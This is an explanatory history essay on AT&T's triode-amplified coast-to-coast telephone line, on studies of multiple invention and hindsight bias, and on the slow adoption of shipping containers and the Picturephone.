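In 1909 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) had lines, exchanges and millions of customers, but nobody in New York could telephone San Francisco. Its engineers knew they lacked a good amplifier, a device that strengthens a weak signal without distorting it. The American inventor Lee de Forest had made a crude one, the Audion, in 1906. Engineers later called tubes of its type triodes because they have three working parts. AT&T put an improved version into service in 1913 and used it to open a coast-to-coast line in 1915. Triodes also made radio broadcasting practical, but most American homes still had no radio in 1930.

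### How speech fades along a wire

A telephone turns speech into a varying electric current. Each mile of wire loses the same fraction of whatever power enters it, mostly as heat, so the signal fades exponentially. If 300 miles of line pass a tenth of the power, the next 300 miles pass a tenth of that, and 3,000 miles pass one ten-billionth:

power received = power sent × (1/10)^(distance ÷ 300)

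Sending a stronger signal hardly helps, since doubling the power adds only 90 miles of range on this line. Ten amplifiers spaced along the route, each multiplying the power by ten, would make up the whole loss. A single amplifier at the far end would have to multiply the power by ten billion, and noise on the line would already have drowned out the speech.

Before they had good amplifiers, engineers tried to reduce the loss per mile by inserting loading coils, made of wire wound on iron cores, about every eight miles. Like Edison's high-resistance lamps, the coils let the wire carry the same power at a higher voltage and a lower current, which reduced the loss. According to *The Conquest of Distance by Wire Telephony* (Shaw, 1944), an insider's history in AT&T's technical journal, coils extended the range of the company's thick long-distance wire about 2.3 times. In the example, a tenth of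 the power would then remain after 690 miles instead of 300, and about one part in 22,000 would remain after 3,000 miles.

The higher voltage also drove more current through damp insulators. AT&T added loading coils to a line from New York to Chicago in 1901 but removed them in 1905, because in wet weather the line could perform worse than one without them. With better insulators, the company opened a loaded line from New York to Denver in May 1911. Frank Jewett, who ran its transmission engineering, had already calculated that a line relying on coils alone could reach San Francisco only with much heavier copper wire, new insulators and new coils across the whole continent, which he judged uneconomical.

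AT&T also had a mechanical amplifier, or repeater, which joined the moving part of an earpiece to a microphone. From 1904 it worked well enough for commercial use, but only on lines without coils and with only one repeater per line. It distorted voices because its diaphragm vibrated most readily in the middle of the speech range, and it amplified faint sounds less than loud ones. Engineers greatly improved it in 1912, but its moving parts still had inertia.

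### Filament, grid and plate

The Audion had no moving parts. It was a glass bulb containing a filament, a metal plate and, between them, a grid of wire. The hot filament gave off electrons, and a battery kept the plate positive so that it attracted them across the bulb and a current flowed through the plate's circuit.

A small negative voltage on the grid repels some of the electrons and reduces the current, while a less negative voltage lets more through. Because the grid is much closer to the filament than the plate is, a change of one volt on the grid can affect the current as much as a change of several volts on the plate. A negative grid collects almost no electrons, so a faint telephone signal has enough power to control it. The battery supplies the extra power in the outgoing signal.

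Gas left in the bulb spoiled this control. In *De Forest Radio Co. v. General Electric Co* (1931), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that above about 20 to 30 volts the electrons hit gas atoms hard enough to knock other electrons out of them. The current then depended on how much gas remained, so it varied between tubes and even in the same tube from one day to the next. At higher voltages the bulb glowed blue and stopped amplifying. With almost all the gas removed, the current followed a fixed rule:

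current ∝ voltage^(3/2)

Doubling the voltage then multiplies the current by about 2.8, whatever traces of gas are left.

### Arnold and Langmuir remove the gas

Wireless operators had used the Audion for years to detect telegraph signals. De Forest demonstrated it to AT&T as an amplifier on 30 and 31 October 1912. It amplified faint speech clearly, but at the levels a telephone line needed, the speech became noisy and distorted, and a blue haze appeared in the tube.

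AT&T had hired the physicist Harold Arnold in 1911 to find an amplifier with practically no inertia. He first saw the Audion on 1 November according to Shaw, or on 14 November according to the U.S. Supreme Court. He recognised at once that gas caused the haze and that a better vacuum would cure it. He and his colleagues also removed a capacitor from the grid circuit because it trapped electrons until they blocked the current. AT&T bought the rights to de Forest's patents, and in October 1913 it put a high-vacuum tube into service on a line between New York and Baltimore.

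Irving Langmuir, a scientist at General Electric, also developed a high-vacuum tube and applied for a patent that same month. He received it in 1925, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1931. In the court's view, anyone with the right training could have combined de Forest's tube with what was already known about high vacuums. John Ambrose Fleming, who invented the two-part tube that preceded the Audion, had described the advantages of a high vacuum in 1905, and the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had published the essential methods and effects in 1910.

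It is less certain how well de Forest understood his own device. General Electric's lawyers used his own statements to argue that he wanted some gas in the tube, though they had an interest in making him look confused. The court found that in 1912 he arranged for some of his amplifying tubes to be pumped out again while hot, and that his employer was running them at 54 volts by that August. He had found part of the solution by experiment, and the judges did not think it mattered whether he knew why it worked.

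The Audion was about seven years old when it first carried commercial telephone calls. Arnold needed a day or so to diagnose its main fault and about a year to produce a usable tube. Most of the delay came earlier, when De Forest had the tube, Lilienfeld had explained the role of the vacuum in a German physics journal, and AT&T had the telephone lines that needed an amplifier. Shaw admits that AT&T's staff felt "considerable chagrin" at not having seen the tube's potential sooner. Arnold had spent most of the previous two years on an amplifier that used a stream of mercury vapour, which never entered commercial service.

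In 1910 AT&T still needed an adequate amplifier, although a poor one already existed. By 1930 the delay in improving it was easy to forget. The appeal judges in *General Electric Co. v. De Forest Radio Co.*, an earlier stage of the same litigation, wrote that the Audion "at once became" the basis of sending sound over great distances.

### New York to San Francisco

A good tube alone was not enough to amplify speech on a telephone line, because the same wires carry speech in both directions. An amplifier that picks up its own output howls, like a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. AT&T used a circuit with two amplifiers, one for each direction, and an artificial line that imitated the electrical behaviour of the real one. The closer the match, the more each tube could amplify without howling. W. L. Richards had invented the circuit in 1895, long before anyone had an amplifier good enough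 to use in it.

The real lines were too irregular to imitate well. Lightning kept magnetising the iron in the loading coils, which changed the coils' properties at random. Engineers redesigned the cores and cut the permitted variation between new coils from 6 percent to 1 percent. Near the Great Salt Lake, crews cleaned salt off the insulators with steam from the boiler of an old steam car. The line also needed 130,000 poles and 2,500 tons of copper wire, according to *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History*.

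Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, made the first coast-to-coast call on 29 July 1914, according to Shaw. The reference publisher EBSCO dates the first successful test a month earlier. The company delayed the public ceremony until 25 January 1915 to suit a world's fair in San Francisco. The line opened with three tube amplifiers, in Pittsburgh, Omaha and Salt Lake City, and soon had six. The table shows the share of power that reached the far end of each line, calculated from Shaw's figures for loss.

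| Line | Amplifiers | Power delivered |
|---|---|---|
| New York–Denver, 1911 | none | 1/700 |
| New York–San Francisco, 1915 | 3, then 6 | 1/100 |
| New York–San Francisco, 1920 | 12 | 1/13 |

Without amplifiers, the 1915 line would have delivered only a millionth of the power. Loading coils slowed the signal, made echoes worse and cut off the higher frequencies of speech, so once amplifiers were good enough, engineers preferred to remove the coils and use more amplifiers. The 1920 line had no loading coils on its open wires.

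The longest telephone line had grown from roughly 950 miles in 1892, between New York and Chicago, to roughly 2,000 miles in 1911. The San Francisco line, completed in 1915, was 3,359 miles long. That was about 9 years ahead of the trend if length had been growing by a steady percentage, and about 21 years ahead if it had been growing by the same number of miles each year. AI Impacts counts ten years as substantial, so the line meets that threshold only under the second assumption. Length was also about to stop being a useful measure, because the line had reached the ocean.

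### The price of a call

A call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70 for the first three minutes and $6.75 for each further minute, according to a *New York Times* report that the website Aphelis reproduces. Three minutes cost about $435 in 2008 money, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Jan. 26, 1915*. The *Times* said that each call tied up $2 million of equipment. To take in that much, the company would have needed nearly 97,000 three-minute calls, or almost seven months of uninterrupted talking on one circuit. This comparison understates what the equipment could earn, because equipment along the route also carried shorter calls and telegraph messages. Vail went ahead with the line even though some of AT&T's directors expected it to lose money.

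Both newspaper reports said that public service would begin around 1 March, although Shaw dates the start of service from the January ceremony. The number of circuits is a rough guide to the traffic that followed. AT&T had three circuits to the Pacific coast in 1915, according to a Bell abstract on Nokia's website, and about 500 by 1944, an average growth of about 19 percent a year. Tubes also let engineers send several signals along one pair of wires at different frequencies. By 1922 the company got nearly 25,000 miles of telegraph channels from about 3,000 miles of physical circuits, according to its staff magazine, Long Lines (1922).

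### How well the telephone fits the missing-piece claim

This is the clearest case so far of a technology that lacked one part. AT&T's telephone network already existed and had paying customers, the gap was measurable, and the company was looking for the part. In April 1909 John Carty, its chief engineer, wrote that loaded wire could reach Denver and that a successful repeater would then connect New York with San Francisco. His forecast held up better than that of Wilbur Wright, who also named his missing part in advance but underestimated how much work the wings and propellers needed.

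The case is weaker as evidence that one component was solely responsible. AT&T's 1911 research plan covered the mechanical repeater, new kinds of amplifier, two-way circuits and the condition of the lines, and the company needed progress on the last three. For a few days in January 1915, AT&T also ran the coast-to-coast line with improved mechanical repeaters. Shaw calls the service fairly satisfactory, though worse than with tubes, so the line would probably have opened on time without Arnold's tube, but with poorer sound.

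The line's opening was no surprise either, because Vail had told the fair's organisers in 1909 that AT&T would try to connect the coasts. The plan depended on an amplifier that nobody at AT&T knew how to build, so it could have failed, but an outsider who read it would have known what to watch for. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that the high-vacuum tube met any long-felt want, and said that in 1913 it had "little or no practical use". That may be true of the wider market, but AT&T installed one that October.

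### From wireless telegraphy to household radio

Early radio transmitters made sparks, which sent out bursts of waves that quickly died away. The bursts could carry Morse code, but speech needs a continuous wave whose strength follows the voice. Electric arcs and large rotating machines could produce continuous waves before the triode tube did, so the first speech transmissions by radio did not depend on it. Tubes were more flexible. A triode keeps generating a steady wave if a circuit returns part of its amplified output to its grid, an arrangement that four inventors claimed. Lescarboura (1922), in *Radio for Everybody*, called the tube "an electrical acrobat" because it could turn direct current into alternating current over a wide range of frequencies.

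Carty had predicted in 1909 that a successful repeater would also solve radio telephony. *Wireless Telephony Now From Washington to Honolulu* (The Electrical Experimenter, 1915) reported that engineers sent speech from a naval station near Washington to Honolulu, 4,900 miles away, on 29 September 1915. Hours earlier, they had reached San Francisco from New York. The same tube thus sharply improved both radio and telephone performance in 1915.

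Broadcasting took another five years, although the parts were available. Most companies thought of radio as a telephone without wires and saw it as a drawback that strangers could listen in. The First World War also halted civilian radio, and rival firms held patents that the others needed. In November 1920 the manufacturer Westinghouse began regular broadcasts from its Pittsburgh station KDKA with the results of the presidential election, hoping to sell receivers. Many early listeners used crystal sets, which had no tubes and needed headphones.

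Telephone companies could sell calls over longer distances to people who already had telephones, but radio manufacturers had to persuade households to buy a new machine, and broadcasters had to provide programs. Radios that had loudspeakers and ran on household electricity became common only in the late 1920s. In the 1930 census, about 40 percent of American households reported having a radio, 24 years after de Forest made the Audion.

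## Multiple inventors, hindsight and hero stories in studies of invention since 1922

Four inventors claimed the feedback circuit, which made a single triode amplify far more strongly and let it generate steady radio waves. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected cases in which several people had independently made the same invention, and concluded that inventions become inevitable once conditions are ready. If they were right, someone else would have supplied the missing part if the celebrated inventor had not. Later scholars disagreed about how much these cases prove. Psychologists and historians studied why an invention looks inevitable afterwards and how one person ends up with the credit.

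### Four claims to the feedback circuit

If a coil returns part of a triode's output to its grid in step with the incoming signal, the tube amplifies it again. The total effect follows a simple formula:

overall amplification = A ÷ (1 − A × f)

A is the amplification of the tube alone, and f is the fraction of the output that returns to the grid. If A is 10, returning 5 percent of the output raises the amplification to 20, 9 percent raises it to 100, and 9.9 percent raises it to 1,000. At 10 percent the formula's denominator is zero, and in practice the tube generates a wave with no incoming signal.

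Edwin Armstrong, an undergraduate at Columbia University, worked out the feedback circuit in 1912 and had a drawing of it notarised on 31 January 1913. He applied for a patent that October and received it a year later. Alexander Meissner, an engineer at the German company Telefunken, patented feedback in 1913 using a different tube. Irving Langmuir of General Electric also filed a claim. Lee de Forest, who had invented the triode, based his claim on a notebook entry from August 1912, in which his assistant recorded that an amplifier produced a steady tone when its output ran back to its input. They were trying to build a telephone amplifier, in which such a tone was a fault. De Forest used feedback to receive radio signals in the spring of 1913 but did not apply for a patent until 1914.

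The contest narrowed to Armstrong and de Forest. Federal courts in New York sided with Armstrong in 1921 and 1922, an appeals court in Washington sided with de Forest in 1924, and the Supreme Court found for de Forest in 1928 and again in 1934. The main question was whether someone who makes a circuit produce an audible tone has invented a generator of radio waves. In 1934 the Supreme Court decided that he has, because raising the pitch took only ordinary adjustments. Many engineers thought the judges had misunderstood the technology. The Institute of Radio Engineers had given Armstrong its medal of honour in 1917, and refused to take it back when he tried to return it after the ruling.

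All four men arrived at the circuit within about two years of one another, although the triode had existed since 1906. Around 1912 several laboratories began to study the tube as an amplifier. Someone who knew of this work could have expected feedback soon, since any amplifier may howl when its output leaks back to its input. A prediction based only on the triode's existence could have been wrong by six years.

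### From Ogburn and Thomas to Merton

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to the writer Kevin Kelly (2010). Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought inventions could not be known in advance, even though the right preconditions made them inevitable.

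Several inventors independently demonstrated electric railways about forty years before the technology had much economic value, and calling the invention "inevitable" can hide that delay. One of the six inventors, Robert Davidson, ran a battery-powered locomotive in Scotland in 1842, but batteries cost far more to run than coal. Electric railways became a business in the 1880s, after engineers had developed efficient generators.

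In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton counted 264 multiple discoveries. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas, proposing that every scientific discovery is potentially a multiple and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) reproduces the passage. A discovery with a single known author might have had several if its author had not published first. Merton also noticed that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery for more than a century.

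### Could chance produce the same pattern?

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a different explanation. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples attract two or three hands, some attract one, and many attract none. When each apple has the same small chance of attracting each hand, the numbers follow a Poisson distribution:

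share of ideas with k finders = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the average number of finders per idea, e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. If m is 1, 37 percent of ideas have no finder, 37 percent have one and 26 percent have more than one. The table compares Merton's cases with the numbers this formula predicts for 1,000 ideas.

| Independent finders | Merton's cases | Expected by chance |
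|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

Merton's list contains only multiples, so it does not directly show what share of ideas were missed. Under Price's model, if a quarter of ideas have several finders, more than a third could have none.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, summaries of his own papers, that the Poisson formula predicts almost all the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. In 1978 he concluded that technical progress is largely indeterminate and that luck plays too big a part for either the genius theory or the inevitability theory to hold. A year later he tested both theories against chance, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the theory that ideas are "in the air".

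The formula fits less well for ideas with many finders. Merton had 11 cases with six or more finders, while the formula predicts fewer than one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in four collections, including Merton's and a database of protein structures. A likely reason is that people pursue some ideas more than others, a difference that a single average hides. If an important idea averages three finders, it would be missed by chance only 5 percent of the time, but an obscure idea that averages 0.1 finders would be missed 90 percent of the time.

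Li and colleagues see their result as support for Merton, because discoveries that cluster must arise from shared historical conditions. But their evidence doesn't show that breakthroughs are inevitable, since the collections omit every idea that nobody found. They built one collection from highly cited papers that had overtaken the same earlier paper, which is a loose test of whether two papers made the same discovery independently. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) warns that the index they used can hide simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites the other.

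Other critics questioned whether the finders were independent. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that communication affects the counts because news of a discovery discourages others from pursuing it. Each success then makes another less likely, contrary to Price's assumption. Merton had conceded part of the sceptics' case in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that inevitability holds only under conditions that are poorly identified, because historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that a funding agency that eliminated "duplicate" research might therefore prevent the discovery.

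### How common multiple invention is

The law professor Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argued that two or more teams worked independently on almost all significant technologies. He reasoned that demand draws many people to the same problem, a newly cheap material makes the same solution practical for all of them, and physical laws limit the designs that work. He added that invention proceeds in steps, and once one step is taken, the next is likely to follow. He was criticizing patent law, which rewards inventors for ideas that others supposedly would not have had.

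Lemley's main evidence does not support "almost all." Ogburn, Thomas and Merton searched for multiples, so their lists show that multiples happen but not how often. Lemley also cited research showing that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But lawsuits are not a random sample of inventions, and a defendant may have had the idea years after the patent holder.

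IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) accused Lemley of getting his facts wrong on Edison, the Wright brothers and Watt, among others. Lemley's account of Edison is too brief, because it credits him with finding a bamboo fibre that worked better in an existing lamp and leaves out the high resistance of Edison's lamp. Lemley is right, however, that Watt improved a machine that others had invented.

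Measuring how often inventions have more than one inventor requires choosing the inventions before looking for rivals. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, did this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and searched for other people who had described a workable version, made a serious attempt, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found at least one such effort for 105 inventions (55 percent) and multiple successes or near-successes for 72 (38 percent). Neither the period nor the type of invention made a clear difference. Potter had to judge how independent each effort was. For example, he left out Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock had apparently studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

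Potter's 38 percent is close to what Price's model predicts. If each idea has one finder on average, 63 percent of ideas are found at least once and 26 percent are found more than once, so multiples make up about 42 percent of the ideas that anyone finds. A high rate of multiple invention is therefore compatible with many equally good ideas going undiscovered, at least for a while. Potter's list can't show whether many did, because it includes only inventions that succeeded.

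In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reached much lower figures for ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had beaten them to the result of their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found independent discovery in 2.9 percent of cases. About 0.02 percent of American patent applications led to formal disputes over who had invented first. Clancy also estimated that later inventors independently reinvent at most about 8 percent of patented inventions within ten years, though he put little weight on that figure.

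Importance probably accounts for much of the gap between Clancy's figures and Potter's. The protein structures that several teams found attracted 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Scientists can often tell in advance which proteins matter, and more teams work on those. Clancy concluded that ideas people recognise as important have many potential discoverers, while ideas whose importance appears only later are fragile. Potter's sample had a high rate of multiples even though it included some inventions whose importance appeared later, such as electrical induction, but he did not calculate a separate rate for them.

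### The date and the size of a jump

Multiple invention is evidence about how much later an invention would have arrived without a particular inventor. Clancy gives an example in which rivals have a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of publishing an idea that its discoverer has dropped. The chance that the idea is still unpublished after twenty years is 54 to 67 percent, but it falls to 12 percent if the yearly chance of publication is 10 percent. Elisha Gray reached the patent office with his telephone hours after Alexander Graham Bell in 1876, so the telephone would probably have arrived at nearly the same time without Bell.

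The number of inventors is much weaker evidence of the size of the gain, so the existence of close rivals to Edison or the Wrights does not prove that progress was gradual. Armstrong's circuit would have amplified a faint signal just as strongly even if Meissner had not built one in Germany. A single tube that could both receive and generate radio waves was a large advance, and four people made it available at about the same time. It is also common for an invention with only one inventor to be a small advance, as most patents are.

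Rivals can make a recorded jump smaller by demonstrating inferior versions first. Joseph Swan's lamps, for example, already lit single buildings. When all the rivals keep their work secret, or when the device does nothing useful until it is complete, the first public success can still be a large jump. An observer who knows that many rivals exist has some warning of the date.

### How hindsight changes the odds

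Historians judge these cases knowing how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement. His participants read a short account of a war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes from the account alone. Each of four other groups was told that a different outcome had happened, and then estimated the same probabilities from the facts in the account.

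| Outcome | Group told no outcome | Group told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace treaty | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with peace treaty | 12% | 27% |

Each outcome seemed 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to people who believed it had happened. Three of the four groups had been given a false ending, so the effect did not depend on the ending being true. Participants also gave more weight to the facts that fitted the ending they had heard. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, and they still overestimated how likely they would have thought it.

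This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Other researchers have found it many times since, but the average effect is modest, and Fischhoff's students had no expert knowledge. It could distort the history of invention. Someone who knows that aeroplanes flew in 1903 may think flight was bound to come then, and may pick out the control system as the obvious missing part, as Fischhoff's readers picked out the facts that fitted their ending. Ogburn and Thomas called the electric railway inevitable after electric trains had been running for forty years.

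### How Watt and the Wrights got their reputations

The institutions that honour inventors also favour single heroes. Academic journals sometimes publish two versions of a discovery side by side so that the researchers can share the credit, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, but technology has no equivalent custom. Patent disputes, such as the one Armstrong lost, usually have one winner.

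*Heroes of Invention* (2007), by the historian Christine MacLeod, traces how Watt became a national hero after his death in 1819. The British had often distrusted inventors as schemers looking for money, and they reserved their grandest monuments for monarchs, soldiers and statesmen. In 1824 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, chaired a public meeting in London to fund a monument to Watt, and King George IV gave £500. The sculptor Francis Chantrey made a colossal statue for Westminster Abbey. MacLeod argues that manufacturers and reformers gained from the campaign because it presented industry, rather than war and the aristocracy, as the source of Britain's greatness.

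The inscription on Watt's statue was more accurate than the legend, praising him for the "improvement of the steam-engine", not its invention. There was no comparable campaign to honor Newcomen. The condenser deserved much of its fame, but the size of the monument reflected British politics in the 1820s as well as the coal the condenser saved.

The Smithsonian Institution tried to shift credit for the aeroplane in the opposite direction. In 1914 it paid Glenn Curtiss $2,000 to rebuild the machine that Langley had failed to fly in 1903 and test it on a lake in New York State. Curtiss had just lost an appeal in his patent case against the Wrights and stood to benefit if an earlier machine proved capable of flight. He altered the wings, bracing and controls and added floats, and the machine made short hops over the water. The Smithsonian then declared that Langley's aeroplane could have flown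 in its original form. It later restored the machine to its 1903 condition and exhibited it as the first aeroplane capable of sustained flight with a person on board.

Orville Wright objected for years, and in 1928 he lent the 1903 Flyer to the Science Museum in London instead. In 1942 the Smithsonian published a list of Curtiss's changes and withdrew its claim. Orville died in January 1948, and that November his executors signed an agreement transferring the Flyer to the Smithsonian for one dollar. Under the agreement, the estate can take the Flyer back if the Smithsonian ever states that an earlier aircraft could carry a person in controlled, powered flight.

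The agreement gives the museum a reason to keep crediting the Wrights, whatever new evidence might appear, but it is not a reason to doubt them. The Smithsonian had withdrawn its claim six years before signing, and the case for the Wrights rests on photographs, witnesses and records from 1903 to 1905.

### Did anyone name the missing part in advance?

Documents from the time can show whether people working on a technology named the supposedly missing part before it arrived, which helps avoid hindsight and the influence of later campaigns. Research plans, letters, lectures and patent applications are better evidence than memoirs if their dates are secure. It also matters what else the writers thought was missing and whether their rivals named something different.

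John Carty's 1909 letter about the telephone repeater passes this check. Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture passes in part, because he named control but underestimated the other work. Edison's lamp does less well, because in autumn 1878 he thought his switch for the platinum lamp had solved the problem. Engineers before Watt knew that Newcomen's engine wasted coal, but no document shows that anyone was looking for a separate condenser. No statement of what printing lacked survives from Gutenberg's workshop.

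Even a part that people identified in advance as missing may not be enough. Hiram Maxim thought flight chiefly needed a light, powerful engine. He built one, but his machine still failed.

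## Containers, videophones and electric cars, where uptake was slow

In 1956 a ship carried truck-sized containers from New Jersey to Texas at a tiny fraction of the usual loading cost. In 1964 visitors to the New York World's Fair could make video calls, and in 1991 Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries, the type that now powers electric cars. In each case the supposed missing part had arrived, but it took ten years or more to have a large effect. Sometimes this was because nobody could yet supply another part at any price, and sometimes because every part existed but one cost more than it was worth to most potential users.

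### Loading the Ideal X

Malcom McLean owned a large American trucking company and wanted to send truck bodies by sea without unpacking them. On 26 April 1956 his converted tanker, the Ideal X, left Newark for Houston with 58 aluminium containers on its deck. According to Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006), loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton, while McLean's staff put the cost for the Ideal X at 15.8 cents. If loading costs fell by 2 percent a year, a 37-fold reduction would take nearly 180 years. The lower figure is the company's own estimate for a single ship, but even a much smaller saving would be a large discontinuity.

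Containers saved far less on a whole shipment than on handling alone. Levinson describes a study of the Warrior, a freighter that took about 5,000 tons of mixed goods, in almost 195,000 separate items, from Brooklyn to Germany in 1954. Handling in the two ports accounted for 36.8 percent of the total cost, so free handling would have saved the shipper little more than a third. The rest paid for the ship, the trucks and trains at either end, and other charges that a container alone did not reduce.

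### Sizes, cranes, dockers and regulators

Containers needed equipment that few ports had. For his first ships, McLean took two large cranes from an idle shipyard in Pennsylvania, had them shortened and moved to Newark and Houston, and strengthened the docks there to bear them. He later fitted cranes to the ships themselves. The shipping company Matson installed a specially designed container crane at Alameda, California, in 1959. Ports also needed acres of open land for stacking containers, and old city piers had little.

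Shipping lines had also chosen sizes to suit their own routes. McLean used 35-foot boxes and Matson used 24-foot ones, so neither could easily carry the other's. In 1964, international committees settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, which excluded both companies' boxes. In 1965 they then chose a design for the steel corner fittings that let cranes lift containers and locks hold them together, but they revised it two years later because it was too weak.

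Dockers had good reason to resist a machine that would replace most of them. In 1958 a union in Puerto Rico kept McLean's new container ships idle for about four months, until his company agreed to employ gangs of 24. In 1960 employers on the American Pacific coast won the right to use machines by paying $5 million a year into a fund for dockers. New York's employers later guaranteed dockers a minimum annual income.

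Regulation on land took longest to change. American officials approved freight rates by type of goods, so a railway could not simply charge per box regardless of its contents. Laws passed in 1980 gave trucking companies and railways much more freedom to set prices and sign long-term contracts with customers. A 1984 law, passed nearly twenty years after the Ideal X was scrapped, did the same for ocean shipping. A shipping line could then more easily sell a single journey from a factory in Asia to a warehouse in Chicago.

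### Freight rates and trade

Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2013), in *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade*, date the adoption of containers in international trade to between 1966 and 1983. Rua (2012), in *Fixed Costs, Network Effects, and the International Diffusion of Containerization*, found that container ports spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Containerized trade grew more slowly and closer to a straight line.

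World trade grew about sevenfold, after inflation, between the early 1960s and 1990. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) estimated how much of that growth containers caused. Countries opened container facilities at different times, and only some products fit into containers, so the paper tested whether trade in suitable products rose faster once the countries at both ends could handle containers. It found large effects. *The Economist* reported in 2013 that the paper's early estimates attributed to containers a 790 percent rise in trade among 22 rich countries over twenty years.

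That rise is ninefold, more than the growth of world trade as a whole, so it probably includes other causes, and the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Countries may have built container ports because they expected trade to grow, and the goods that fit into containers were mostly manufactures, for which demand was growing anyway.

Shipping costs complicate the view that containers transformed trade. In *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, Hummels (2007) found that ocean freight costs, relative to the value of the goods, were not much lower than in the 1950s. Increases in other costs had largely offset the gains from better technology. Air freight had become about ten times cheaper.

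Both findings can be true. Containers may have helped trade by keeping freight rates from rising. Freight rates also leave out much of what shippers gained. Cranes unloaded in hours what had taken gangs of men days, and locked containers reduced theft and breakage, so manufacturers might have traded more even if rates stayed the same. Still, Hummels's result is strong evidence against inferring the container's economic value from the 37-fold fall in loading costs.

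### AT&T's Picturephone, 1964 to 1974

AT&T, whose engineers had used the triode to carry calls across America, demonstrated its Picturephone at the 1964 New York World's Fair. Visitors queued to make video calls to an exhibit at Disneyland, according to Flashbak, a popular history website. That summer the company opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, and few people paid for one.

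Carrying the picture was the expensive part of a video call. A telephone call used less than 4,000 cycles a second of bandwidth, while the Picturephone sold in 1970 needed about a million. Each set used three pairs of telephone wires instead of one, with equipment along the route to restore the signal. On long-distance digital lines, AT&T planned to give each video call the capacity of 96 voice calls. At $16 for three minutes, a video call therefore brought in less than the same capacity would have earned from ordinary calls.

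Commercial videophone service began in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970, with 38 sets in eight companies. Subscribers paid $160 a month, well over $1,000 in today's money. AT&T executives had forecast a million sets in use by 1980. Instead, the number of users peaked at 453 in early 1973, and by the end of July 1974 only five sets were in service. Those counts come from Museum of the Fallen, an anonymous website, so they are less certain than the rapid collapse itself. *Stories of Tech Failure* (Crotty, 2014) puts the cost to AT&T at nearly half a billion dollars.

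### Price, network size and demand

Historians and commentators have offered three main explanations for the Picturephone's failure, and price is the simplest. A commenter on the online discussion *Why did the PicturePhone fail?* thought that 99 percent of potential users could not have considered paying $160 a month. The same commenter pointed out that a Picturephone is useless if the person at the other end does not have one.

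The effect of network size, the second explanation, is easy to estimate. In a city with a million telephones, 453 Picturephones scattered at random would let a subscriber see about one in every 2,200 people they called. The real odds were better because companies bought sets for colleagues who spoke to each other often, but most of their customers and suppliers did not have one and had little reason to go first. The early telephone overcame the same problem, partly because businesses could rent a pair for a single private line. Its subscribers also had no cheaper way to talk at a distance, whereas the Picturephone had to be worth its price to people who could already make ordinary calls.

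Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* argues for the third explanation, that people did not want to be seen, and calls the Picturephone a solution in search of a problem. Better technologies later served its other uses, such as displaying charts from a computer. In 1992 AT&T tried again with a $1,500 videophone that worked over an ordinary line with no special monthly charge. It also failed, which is consistent with low demand, but its picture was small and jerky, so the failure does not show how many people would have wanted a good one.

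*Picturephone and the information age* (Lipartito, 2003) is about the social meaning of the Picturephone's failure. NYU's online exhibit *Illusion of Failure* quotes Lipartito's remark that after such a project fails, "others continue along the same road". Later events support him and suggest that the idea itself had value. By about 2010 many households had a broadband connection they had bought for other purposes, and laptops and phones came with cameras. Software compressed the video by sending mainly what changed from one frame to the next, so a call could use less than a megabit a second instead of the 6.3 megabits AT&T had planned. Millions of people already owned the equipment, and the extra cost of seeing the other person fell almost to nothing.

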